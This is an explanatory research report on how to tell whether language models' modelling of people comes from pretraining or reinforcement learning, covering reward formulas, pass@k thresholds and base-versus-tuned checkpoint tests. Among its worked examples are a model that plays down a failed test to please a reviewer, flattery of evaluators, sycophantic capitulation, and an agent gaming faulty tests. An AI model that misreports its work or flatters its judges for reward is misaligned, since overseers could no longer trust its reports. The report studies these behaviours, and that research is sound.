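# How to Tell Whether Human Modelling in Language Models Comes from Pretraining or Reinforcement Learning

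## What human modelling is and where it could come from

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Repeating that step produces text. Developers turn such a program into an assistant like ChatGPT or Claude by training it in stages, first on a very large body of text and later on example replies and rewards. The finished assistant can often work out a good deal about people: what a character in a story believes, roughly how old a user is, which answer a reader is going to like. Human modelling means inferring a person's beliefs, knowledge, emotions, traits or likely approval, and using the inference in an output. (An earlier usage was wider. *Thoughts on Human Models* applied the phrase "human models" to any learned model of human values or of other aspects of human thinking, and gave reasons for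 caution about AI designs that rely on them.)

Human modelling could come from pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. It could also produce human modelling, at least when the score depends on what a person thinks of the output.

### Three cases

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected both to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then explained that this was wrong, keeping the facts separate from Pat's false belief.

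Human modelling can also target a user's traits. *Language Models Model Us* reports that GPT-3.5-turbo could accurately infer demographic information about essay writers from their text alone. A chatbot does this kind of human modelling when it guesses from a user's wording that the user is fourteen, or never went to university, and then simplifies its explanation.

Now suppose a model has written some code, one of the tests has failed, and the model has to summarise the work for a reviewer. If the summary plays down the failure because reviewers tend to approve of confident summaries, a guess about the reviewer has shaped the output.

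These cases involve three different people: someone in the text, its author, and a judge of the model's own output. Characters and authors are common in books and web pages, but a judge about to score the model's next reply is much rarer, so evidence about Pat does not automatically apply to the reviewer.

### Represented, used, said

A model *represents* a human state if its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads, carry information about that state. It *uses* the state if that information changes its output. It *says* the state if its output describes the state in words. The evidence later in this report often concerns only one of these levels.

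Andreas distinguishes representing information about an author from using it, and built a toy experiment that shows both. The experiment used an imaginary encyclopaedia with three types of author, some who believe the statements in set A, some who believe those in set B, and some who believe everything in both. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents, each by a single author, and trained a small network to predict them without any author labels. A simple classifier could read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy, so the network represented the author's type. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type documents, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time, so the network also used this information to produce its output.

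Even the claim that a real model represents something about its user needs care. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a Llama 2 chat model. Their accuracies range from 0.94 to 0.98 when a prompt asks the model about the user. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares them with a classifier that sees only short sequences of words and letters and uses no language model. It does about as well, scoring 0.98 against the probe's 0.98 for age and 0.97 against 0.96 for education, because the role-played users' wording revealed these attributes. The model may still represent its user, but these accuracies cannot establish that it does.

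A model can use a cue about a person without mentioning it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes "implicit personalization", in which a model deduces a user's background from the prompt and adjusts its replies. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) gives an example in which the reply to a question about the American politician Jesse Jackson Jr. was blunter and legally more precise when the question was written in African American English or Singlish than when the user stated a Black or Singaporean identity. The wording clearly affected the reply, but it is harder to tell whether the model inferred who was asking or just matched an informal register.

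The reverse also happens, when a model identifies a character's mental state but fails to predict what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on short scenarios using questions with two options. The model was right 99.4% of the time about a character's mental state, but only 28.9% of the time about what the character would do next. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the model systematically favoured the wrong option. Reminding it of the mental state raised the score to 63.2%. At least part of the failure was therefore in applying the mental state, which a test of identifying mental states alone would have missed.

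Asking the model can also understate what it represents. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had six base models and their post-trained versions judge whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made these answers worse on average, though it corrected several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. Although neither judgement concerns a mental state, the results matter for human modelling because they show that a training stage can change what a model says while leaving most of what it represents in place.

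### The training stages

Pretraining optimises next-token prediction. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, says pretraining usually uses 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and documents.

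Mid-training keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, selected mix of data, which often includes instructions and dialogues. For one openly documented model, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of mid-training, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given "The president of the United States in 2006 was", a Llama base model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about Jeb Bush and John McCain. Because of mid-training, a base model may already have been trained on plenty of text in which an assistant answers a user, so it can't be assumed to reflect human text only.

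All training after pretraining is called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to predict example replies to prompts, token by token. Lambert puts the number of SFT examples at about 10,000 for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for the open model Tülu 3 in 2024.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) needs comparisons. People, or nowadays often another AI, see two replies to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model $r$ on these choices so that the winner $y_w$ tends to score above the loser $y_l$:

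$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model, written $\pi$, then generates replies of its own, the reward model scores them, and training shifts $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term penalises drift from the model as it was before this stage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the same objective and the same kind of comparisons, but trains the language model directly, without a separate reward model. It makes preferred replies more probable relative to rejected ones, and the model doesn't generate any text during this training.

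Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the code passes the tests or the final number is correct. The score therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the reply.

SFT and DPO make it harder to attribute an ability to either pretraining or reinforcement learning, because each has something in common with both. SFT trains the model to imitate replies, but someone chose or wrote those replies because they were good, so the model can pick up approval-seeking habits by copying them. DPO trains the model on judgements of approval, but only for replies that already exist, so the model never gets to try something new and find out that it pleases. An ability that appears at either stage is therefore weak evidence of its origin on its own. A study that compares only the base model with the finished assistant cannot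 show whether the change happened at one of these stages.

### Two accounts

On the imitation account, human modelling is a by-product of predicting what people write. Andreas describes how a person with beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate, then writes something. The model is trained only on the writing, but the writer's beliefs constrain what comes next, so inferring them improves prediction. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) makes the same point about feelings, noting that an angry customer and a satisfied one write different messages. Andreas also recounts a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network only to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, predicting positive or negative ratings with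 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit's value controlled the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

Yudkowsky (2023) extends the argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, claiming that it is harder to predict someone's made-up nonsense words than to invent them. The inventor can say whatever comes to mind, while predicting the words is easier with a model of the thoughts behind them. This argument is about the task, and commenters on the essay pointed out that one can infer little from a task's best possible solution about how close a particular network gets to it.

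Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the current version in *The Persona Selection Model*. They hold that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Their example suits the question better than Pat's story because they used the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Andreas used an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, which had already been through post-training. In the story the base model completed, Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job, and David quietly gives her a lukewarm one.

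*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) provides evidence against a strong reading of this account. It compares the mental states that GPT-4o, now an old model, inferred in two settings. The model's inferences about beliefs in one setting reliably predicted those in the other (a correlation of 0.78), but its inferences about other kinds of mental state did not. Prediction may have given that model a collection of useful partial tricks rather than a general theory of minds.

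On the instrumental account, human modelling develops because it helps the model earn reward. The 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* describes a hypothetical company that trains one model on many tasks, with human evaluators supplying much of the reward. When the evaluators are wrong and the model has better information, an honest answer earns less reward than the answer they already believe. They can also be swayed by charm and the appearance of hard work. Training therefore rewards an accurate picture of the evaluators' psychology, and the essay compares the model to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading.

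*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025) states the general principle that reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal patterns lead to rewarded behaviour. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a reward model's score. An agent that only tries to pass the correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the faulty tests and scores well with the reward model. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries. The essay says many current models probably finish training without finding some of the tricks that would have been rewarded, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. It predicts that imitation will matter less as developers apply more reinforcement learning.

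The two accounts overlap more than their slogans suggest. The 2022 essay itself says that accurate text prediction pushes models towards "intuitive psychology". The disagreement is over what the reward adds, and pushed to their purer forms the accounts imply different results:

| What one looks at | Imitation account | Instrumental account |
|---|---|---|
| A well-prompted base model | Human modelling is already there, including guesses about what readers like | Characters and authors, perhaps; little that aims at a judge of the model's own replies |
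| Reinforcement learning on human approval | The model uses existing inferences more, or differently | Modelling of the judge grows as training goes on |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code with a sound automatic check | Much the same inferences remain available | Little growth, because predicting people earns nothing |
| The same base model with a different judge | Similar modelling under both judges | Modelling follows the tastes and blind spots of each judge |

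The row on automatic checks needs a qualification, because questions about minds can also have checkable answers. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for answering such questions correctly. This did about 10% better than supervised fine-tuning on complex higher-order questions, which ask what one person thinks another believes. A reward can evidently train this skill without human approval. It is less clear whether the training creates new abilities. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) suggests that RLVR-trained models do better on such tasks because they more reliably apply abilities they already have, and that they gain no new ways of reasoning.

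### Why the answer matters

Where human modelling comes from determines what a developer should change. If it comes from the text, the developer should change the training data. Marks and colleagues favour adding stories about admirable AI systems to pretraining or mid-training. If it comes from the reward, the developer should change who or what gives the score, because further reinforcement learning could bring back behaviour that curating the text had removed. The source also affects what to expect as training compute shifts towards RLVR, a trend Lambert describes. On the instrumental account, more training against sound tests of code should add little human modelling, while more training against human or AI judges should add a lot, mostly about those judges. On the imitation account, neither kind of training should add much that the base model lacked, though both could change how readily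 the model uses what it has. Marks and colleagues, who lean towards imitation, concede that this account may hold less well as post-training grows.

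## Stating a claim that an experiment can decide

The claim that human modelling "comes from pretraining" has at least two readings. It could mean that the model already had the ability when pretraining ended, or that the finished assistant would lack the ability if it had been pretrained on different text. The first can be true while the second is false, because reinforcement learning might have produced the same ability in a model pretrained on other text.

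Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to drop a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one, has a similar problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that disagree about whether it originates in pretraining, instruction tuning or preference optimisation. Specifying the behaviour resolves part of the conflict. In the paper's tests of 13 open checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), every base model showed deference, moving towards the user's stated view. Capitulation, giving up an earlier answer when the user objects, was largely absent from base models but present in every post-trained checkpoint.

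### Asking what would have happened otherwise

A testable claim specifies a behaviour, a set of prompts, a readout (the rule that turns outputs into a measurement) and another training run to compare with. For the model that plays down a failed test for its reviewer, we can compare how often it does this with how often it would if training had stopped before reinforcement learning. We can also compare it with how often the model would do this after equally long reinforcement learning with a different reward, such as one that depends only on the tests.

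The answers can differ. Suppose the model plays down 5% of failures before reinforcement learning, 30% after training on reviewers' ratings, and 28% after training on test results alone. Reinforcement learning on the ratings added 25 percentage points, but using test results instead would have prevented only 2 of them. Perhaps both rewards led the model to write shorter summaries, and it cut the failures first. A researcher who only compared the model before and after training on the ratings would have attributed the increase to the reviewers.

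The result of such a comparison is one of five verdicts about what a stage did to a behaviour:

| Verdict | Before the stage | After the stage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Created | The behaviour does not appear within a sampling budget fixed in advance | It appears | The model learns to flatter a judge in a way it never tried before |
| Amplified | It appears occasionally | It appears more often | Replies tailored to the user go from rare to usual |
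| Redirected | The model makes an inference for one purpose | It makes the same inference for another | Guessing what a character wants to hear becomes guessing what the reviewer wants to hear |
| Made visible | The ability is there, but the test misses it | The test detects it | A base model tracks Pat's false belief but rambles when asked to pick A or B |
| Suppressed | The behaviour appears | It becomes rare or disappears | The model stops remarking that a user seems fourteen, but still simplifies its explanation |

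A study can easily mistake a training stage that redirects an existing ability for one that creates a new ability. If the study counts only flattery aimed at reviewers, the count may go from zero to many even though the model could already make the inference behind it. Telling redirection from creation therefore takes evidence about what happens inside the model. A study can also wrongly credit a stage with an ability when the stage only taught the model to answer in the expected format.

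### How much a reward can do without a new ability

Amplification deserves special attention because it can look so much like creation. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the previous section (expected reward minus a penalty for drift) has a best possible solution with a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a complete reply, and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability of that reply before reinforcement learning. As before, $r(x,y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the penalty strength. The distribution $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be divided by a constant $Z(x)$, its sum over all replies, to make the probabilities add up to 1. The starting model $\pi_0$ has often already been through SFT, in which case the formula describes a change from that model,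 not from the base model.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the result needs very little machinery. Solving the formula for $r$ and putting it back into the objective gives, for any candidate distribution $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

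Suppose a model tailors its reply to the user 2% of the time. A tailored reply earns a reward of 1, every other reply earns 0, and $\beta = 0.2$. The formula multiplies the weight of tailored replies by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5 \approx 148$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$\frac{0.02 \times 148.4}{0.02 \times 148.4 + 0.98} \approx 0.75$$

The model now tailors three out of four replies, although it could already produce each of these tailored replies. On a benchmark, this would look like a large new skill.

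A second result gives the direction of change for any behaviour, including one that the reward does not mention. Write $\lambda = 1/\beta$ for the strength of the reward's pull, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if not. The expected rate of the behaviour is

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h] = \frac{\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\, h(y)}{\sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}$$

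Differentiating this fraction with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]}{d\lambda} = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[h\,r] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[h]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(h, r)$$

So the behaviour becomes more common as long as replies that show it receive more reward than average. The covariance is taken under the current distribution, which changes with $\lambda$. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a closely related identity to analyse agreement with users' false beliefs.

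In the example, $h$ and $r$ coincide, so the covariance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the current rate. The covariance grows from about 0.02 at the start to 0.25 when the rate reaches one half, so the rate climbs slowly at first and then quickly. It is 2% at $\lambda = 0$, 13% at $\lambda = 2$ and 53% at $\lambda = 4$. Because reweighting can produce seemingly sudden changes like this one, as Li and Liu (2026) point out in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, a sudden jump is poor evidence that an ability is new.

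The covariance also matters in training without a human judge. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and that tailored replies are correct 60% of the time and other replies 30% of the time. With the same $\beta$, the share of tailored replies rises from 2% to about 4%, even though the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval. A small rise in human modelling under automatic checks therefore does not by itself show that the checks were flawed.

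### Where the formula stops working

Real training does not reach this optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms optimise approximations of the objective. A more basic obstacle is that a reward can only strengthen behaviour the model tries.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, demonstrates this with two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit, wrapping round after nine. Qu trained three small models on each operation separately, never on the two combined. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning on combined problems, two of the models still scored zero. According to the formula, a strong enough reward can make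 any reply common if its probability is above zero, but in practice these models apparently never produced a correct solution for the reward to reinforce.

The third model, Gemma-3-1B, went from zero to 48%. According to its training logs, before reinforcement learning it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. It apparently learned enough from those rare successes to solve test problems it had never solved before. The formula can't account for this because it treats every prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. For human modelling, this means that rewards from code reviewers could change how a model talks to a grieving user, and we couldn't predict the size of the change from the model's earlier replies to grieving users.

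The formula also makes it too easy to call something "present in the base model". A language model assigns practically every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, including a perfect piece of manipulation. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expanding capability as solving a problem that the base model cannot solve with any number of attempts. Taken literally, that definition would count almost nothing as created by reinforcement learning. Li and Liu instead ask what a model can practically produce with a finite budget, which requires a threshold.

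### Sampling many times to set a threshold

One can set the threshold using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled replies succeeds. If each reply succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. With 128 samples, one would find the 2% behaviour described above about 92% of the time, but a one-in-a-million behaviour only about 0.01% of the time.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR mostly made existing solutions more likely but made some harder to find, an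 effect this report calls suppression.

Later results make that conclusion look too general. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of familiar complexity, but reinforcement learning on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 points. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent whose best of two attempts beat its starting model's best of sixteen. However, a solution that the starting model produces 1% of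 the time would appear in only 15% of sets of sixteen attempts, so amplification could still explain much of that result.

Pass@k can mislead in tests of human modelling, because these often have few possible answers. On a question with two options, like those Saxena and colleagues used, random guessing gives a pass@10 of 99.9%. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for this reason. Free-form replies need a judge, whose false positives can also inflate pass@k. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary replies as tailored, a model that never tailors its replies would still get a pass@256 of 92%.

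*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter measure, Cover@τ, as the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Averaged over five mathematics tasks, the starting model solved 15% of problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1% at least four-fifths of the time. After training with a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, the figures were 23% and 12%. Most of the gain was in reliability, which pass@k at a large $k$ would not show.

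The right values of $k$ and τ depend on the purpose. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) calls a problem out of reach if the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is at most 40%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt, and says that its cut-offs are "not fundamental constants". *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies much rarer events, because a model that answers billions of queries will produce behaviour that no small test would show. The threshold can be higher for attribution, because a base model that tailors its reply once in a million attempts hardly explains an assistant that tailors most of its replies. Qu recommends fixing thresholds before looking at the results of post-training, then checking whether other thresholds would change the conclusion.

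The prompt matters as much as the number of samples. Yue and colleagues deliberately gave their base models no worked examples, although a few examples can make a base model far more competent. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how much help of this kind a task needs by the length of the shortest program that reaches a target performance using the pretrained model. By that standard, a behaviour that needs only a one-line prompt is much closer to being already present in the pretrained model than one that needs thousands of training examples.

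### When neither stage is enough alone

Even with a good threshold, asking what percentage of a behaviour comes from each stage may have no answer. Another part of Qu's experiment shows why. A small Qwen2.5 model first learned only one of the two string operations. Qu then gave it 300 worked examples of combined problems, reinforcement learning, both, or neither. Its success rates on a single attempt were:

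| | No reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No worked examples | 0% | 0% |
| 300 worked examples | 0.5% | 39.9% |

If we add the examples first, they contribute half a point and reinforcement learning gets about 99% of the credit. If we add reinforcement learning first, it contributes nothing and the examples get all the credit. Averaging the two orders would give each about half, but that split is a convention and adds no information about the model. The table does show an interaction of 39.4 points, the amount by which the joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate ones.

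Geneticists have had this argument about nature and nurture. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (first published in 1974), Lewontin (2006) gives the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick makes no sense. Lewontin adds that even a statistical division of the variation holds only for the population studied. Qu's results have the same limitation. Increasing the number of worked examples from 100 to 300 raised reinforcement learning's "share" from zero to almost everything, though the change was in the other stage.

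Percentages would be less misleading if interactions between pretraining and reinforcement learning were small. Many evolutionary biologists assume that interactions between genes and environments are small, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* entry, but the same assumption looks risky for training stages. Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data used a particular story setting. The same reinforcement learning carried skills over to that setting when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0% or 0.1%. These are toy problems, and human modelling may behave differently. However, a study that varies only one stage cannot measure the interaction, so its result should be stated only for the version of the other stage it used, as in "with this base model, this reward added 20 points".

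### Rewards that arrive by imitation

Reward can also affect the model under study indirectly, by training a different model whose replies become training data. Suppose developers train a teacher model with the reward from the earlier example until it tailors 75% of its replies, then use those replies for SFT on a student model. A student that fits the data perfectly will also tailor 75% of its replies, although its own training used no reward. Li and Liu stress that the SFT objective does not specify where the replies came from.

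SFT data commonly includes replies written by other models, as Olmo 3's does. Yue and colleagues found that training on such replies can give a student reasoning patterns from its teacher that its own base model lacked. Someone comparing checkpoints could therefore correctly find that a behaviour appeared during SFT but miss the reward that produced it in the teacher.

Many users mistakenly blamed RLHF when they noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 gave unusually uniform answers. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* recounts how it later emerged that OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples. OpenAI had therefore used ratings to choose which samples the model imitated, but had not used reinforcement learning. Some of the best-known examples of uniform answers did not recur in text-davinci-003, which had been trained with RLHF, though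 commenters disputed how much that result showed.

Pretraining can also pass on the effects of reward training. If a pretraining corpus includes conversations with chatbots, a base model can learn from them how a reward-trained assistant flatters its users. Finding flattery in that base model would show that the model's own post-training was unnecessary for it. The imitation account requires human writing to be sufficient, which this finding would not show.

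Changing who writes the examples can separate the two. For SFT, the teacher answers the same prompts before and after its reinforcement learning, and a copy of the student is trained on each set of replies. If the student trained on the later replies flatters more, the difference comes from the teacher's reinforcement learning. Repeating the experiment with a different reward would show whether approval was the cause. For pretraining, the equivalent is to remove the chatbot conversations and train again, which is much more expensive and depends on being able to recognise them.

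## Comparing a base model with its post-trained descendants

When developers have released a checkpoint from every stage of training, researchers can do an attribution study without training a model themselves. They give each checkpoint the same test and look for the stage at which the score changes. This takes little compute, but a base model continues documents while an assistant answers messages, so an unsuitable prompt or scoring rule can create a score difference that training did not cause.

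### The checkpoints and the test items

The lineage, or sequence of checkpoints from one base model to one released model, should include every training stage. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, have public checkpoints after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR. Tülu 3 applies the same post-training stages to Meta's Llama 3.1, but Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so outsiders can't check whether it contained the test items.

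The training stages of Hugging Face's SmolLM3 are less cleanly separated. After the checkpoint its developers call "base", the model went through mid-training on reasoning text, then SFT and APO (a variant of DPO). The final model is a weighted average of the APO checkpoint and a long-text checkpoint, so a change at that last step can't be attributed to any one kind of training.

The test items should be the same for every checkpoint and absent from the training data. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) used 192 short passages that Trott and colleagues wrote in 2023. Kouwenhoven and colleagues first searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of the passages there. In one passage, David leaves some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. David either watches her move it or is out at the time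 and falsely believes the wine is still in the garage. The model has to complete the last sentence, which refers to his belief either explicitly ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implicitly ("David goes to get the wine from the").

The passages also vary which location comes first and which comes last, so a model that always picks the last one scores 50%. Because the 192 passages are 12 stories in 16 versions each, they are not independent tests, and error bars should allow for the shared stories.

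### A prompt the base model can read

There are four common formats:

| Format | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain completion, such as an unfinished sentence | Every checkpoint can read exactly the same text | It may understate what an assistant can do |
| Role tags, meaning ordinary words like "User:" and "Assistant:" | The test can include an objection to a first answer | The base model may imitate assistants it has read about |
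| Chat template, the special markers used in assistant training | People use the finished assistant this way | The base model may never have learned the markers |
| Worked examples before the question | They show the base model how to answer | They may teach the behaviour as well as the format |

A chat template can fail completely on a base model. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when given one. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) gives a reason for this in another base model, where the chat markers' embeddings are all zero because training on them starts only later. Other base models can handle the template. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with and without it, and the tuned model agreed with a reference ranking better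 than its base model did in both cases. However, the template greatly enlarged the score margins of two tuned models.

Plain completion avoids this problem but may put the tuned model at a disadvantage. For this reason, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) first gave base and tuned models identical passages, then retested 21 tuned models with questions in their own templates. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) instead gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question. Each model gets a natural prompt, but the models then differ in prompt wording as well as training. A tuned model's own template isn't always its best format, since *Gaperon* (2025) reports that some tuned models did better on certain tasks without one.

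Worked examples help because base models follow demonstrations more readily than instructions, according to *InfiX-V1* (2026). It also warns that a trailing space can change a base model's score, so the exact text should stay fixed across checkpoints. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) puts four solved examples before each question and keeps the same four when it changes the template, so that differences between templates can't come from the examples. In tests of sycophancy, the examples shouldn't all agree with the user, because the prompt would then teach the model to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues alternated between agreeing and disagreeing examples in one of their tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026).

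The most informative design tests both models in both prompt formats. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games, such as bargaining over money. A model won a comparison if its predictions correlated better with the real choices. With each model in its usual format, the base models won 213 comparisons and lost 22, a ratio of 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both got plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both got the chat template. The base models therefore kept their advantage when the formats matched, though it was smaller.

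In these games, post-training usually made models worse at predicting people. But on games played only once, where people stay closer to what game theory recommends, the post-trained models beat the base models at prediction by 4.1 to 1. Whether a training stage helps or hurts can therefore depend on which human behaviour the test measures.

### Answer probabilities or judged text

For a test with two possible answers, one can compare the probabilities that the model gives them. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, used the log-odds of the two locations in the passages about David:

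$$\ell = \log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

Here "start" is the object's original location and "end" is its current one. A positive $\ell$ is correct if the character has a false belief and incorrect if the character saw the move. This readout needs no judge, and it isn't affected by a base model's tendency to keep generating text after its answer.

Accuracy alone discards some information. If $\ell$ averages 3 for false beliefs and 1 for true ones, the model might get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong, even though it clearly distinguishes the two kinds. A study should therefore also report the difference between the two averages, which removes any constant preference for one location.

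Probabilities are also hard to interpret if the model assigns much of its probability to text other than the permitted answers. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart excluded pairs in which either model assigned the permitted answers less than 80% of its probability on average. With some of their natural-language prompts, the base models assigned those answers so little probability that the comparison was impossible. Words that split into several tokens are another problem, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues computed the probability of the complete word.

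The alternative is to have the model generate text and then score it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) prefers generated answers because tokenisation and answer length can bias probabilities, and because some commercial models don't reveal them. It notes that the scores may then reflect the ability to follow instructions as well as knowledge, which is a serious drawback when one of the models is a base model. But flattery in a long piece of advice has no fixed answer whose probability can be measured, so it is hard to avoid using a judge to score it.

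### Checking that the model understood the story

A base model may fail a question about beliefs because it lost track of the story, which factual questions can detect. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared five Llama and Mistral base models with their post-trained versions, using the probabilities of answers A and B after a plain prompt. On factual questions, such as where a stethoscope was at the beginning, the base models gave the right answer an average probability of 0.54 to 0.66. Post-training raised this average in all five pairs, by 0.05 to 0.29.

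On questions about people who were being deceived, such as what a shopper will do with tea they don't know is toxic, post-training lowered the score in all five pairs, by 0.05 to 0.16. Worse reading doesn't easily explain the decline. But the base models scored so close to chance on the only 20 factual questions that their failures on the other questions are weak evidence about human modelling. The researchers used no worked examples, so some of the difficulty may have been with using the letters A and B to answer.

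Asking factual questions about the same stories is better. Rivière and colleagues added four to each of the 192 passages: where the object was at the start, where it was at the end, who put it in its original location and who moved it. A study could then compare two checkpoints on the passages for which both answered these questions correctly. Using a different set for each checkpoint would be a mistake, because the weaker one would be tested mostly on easy stories.

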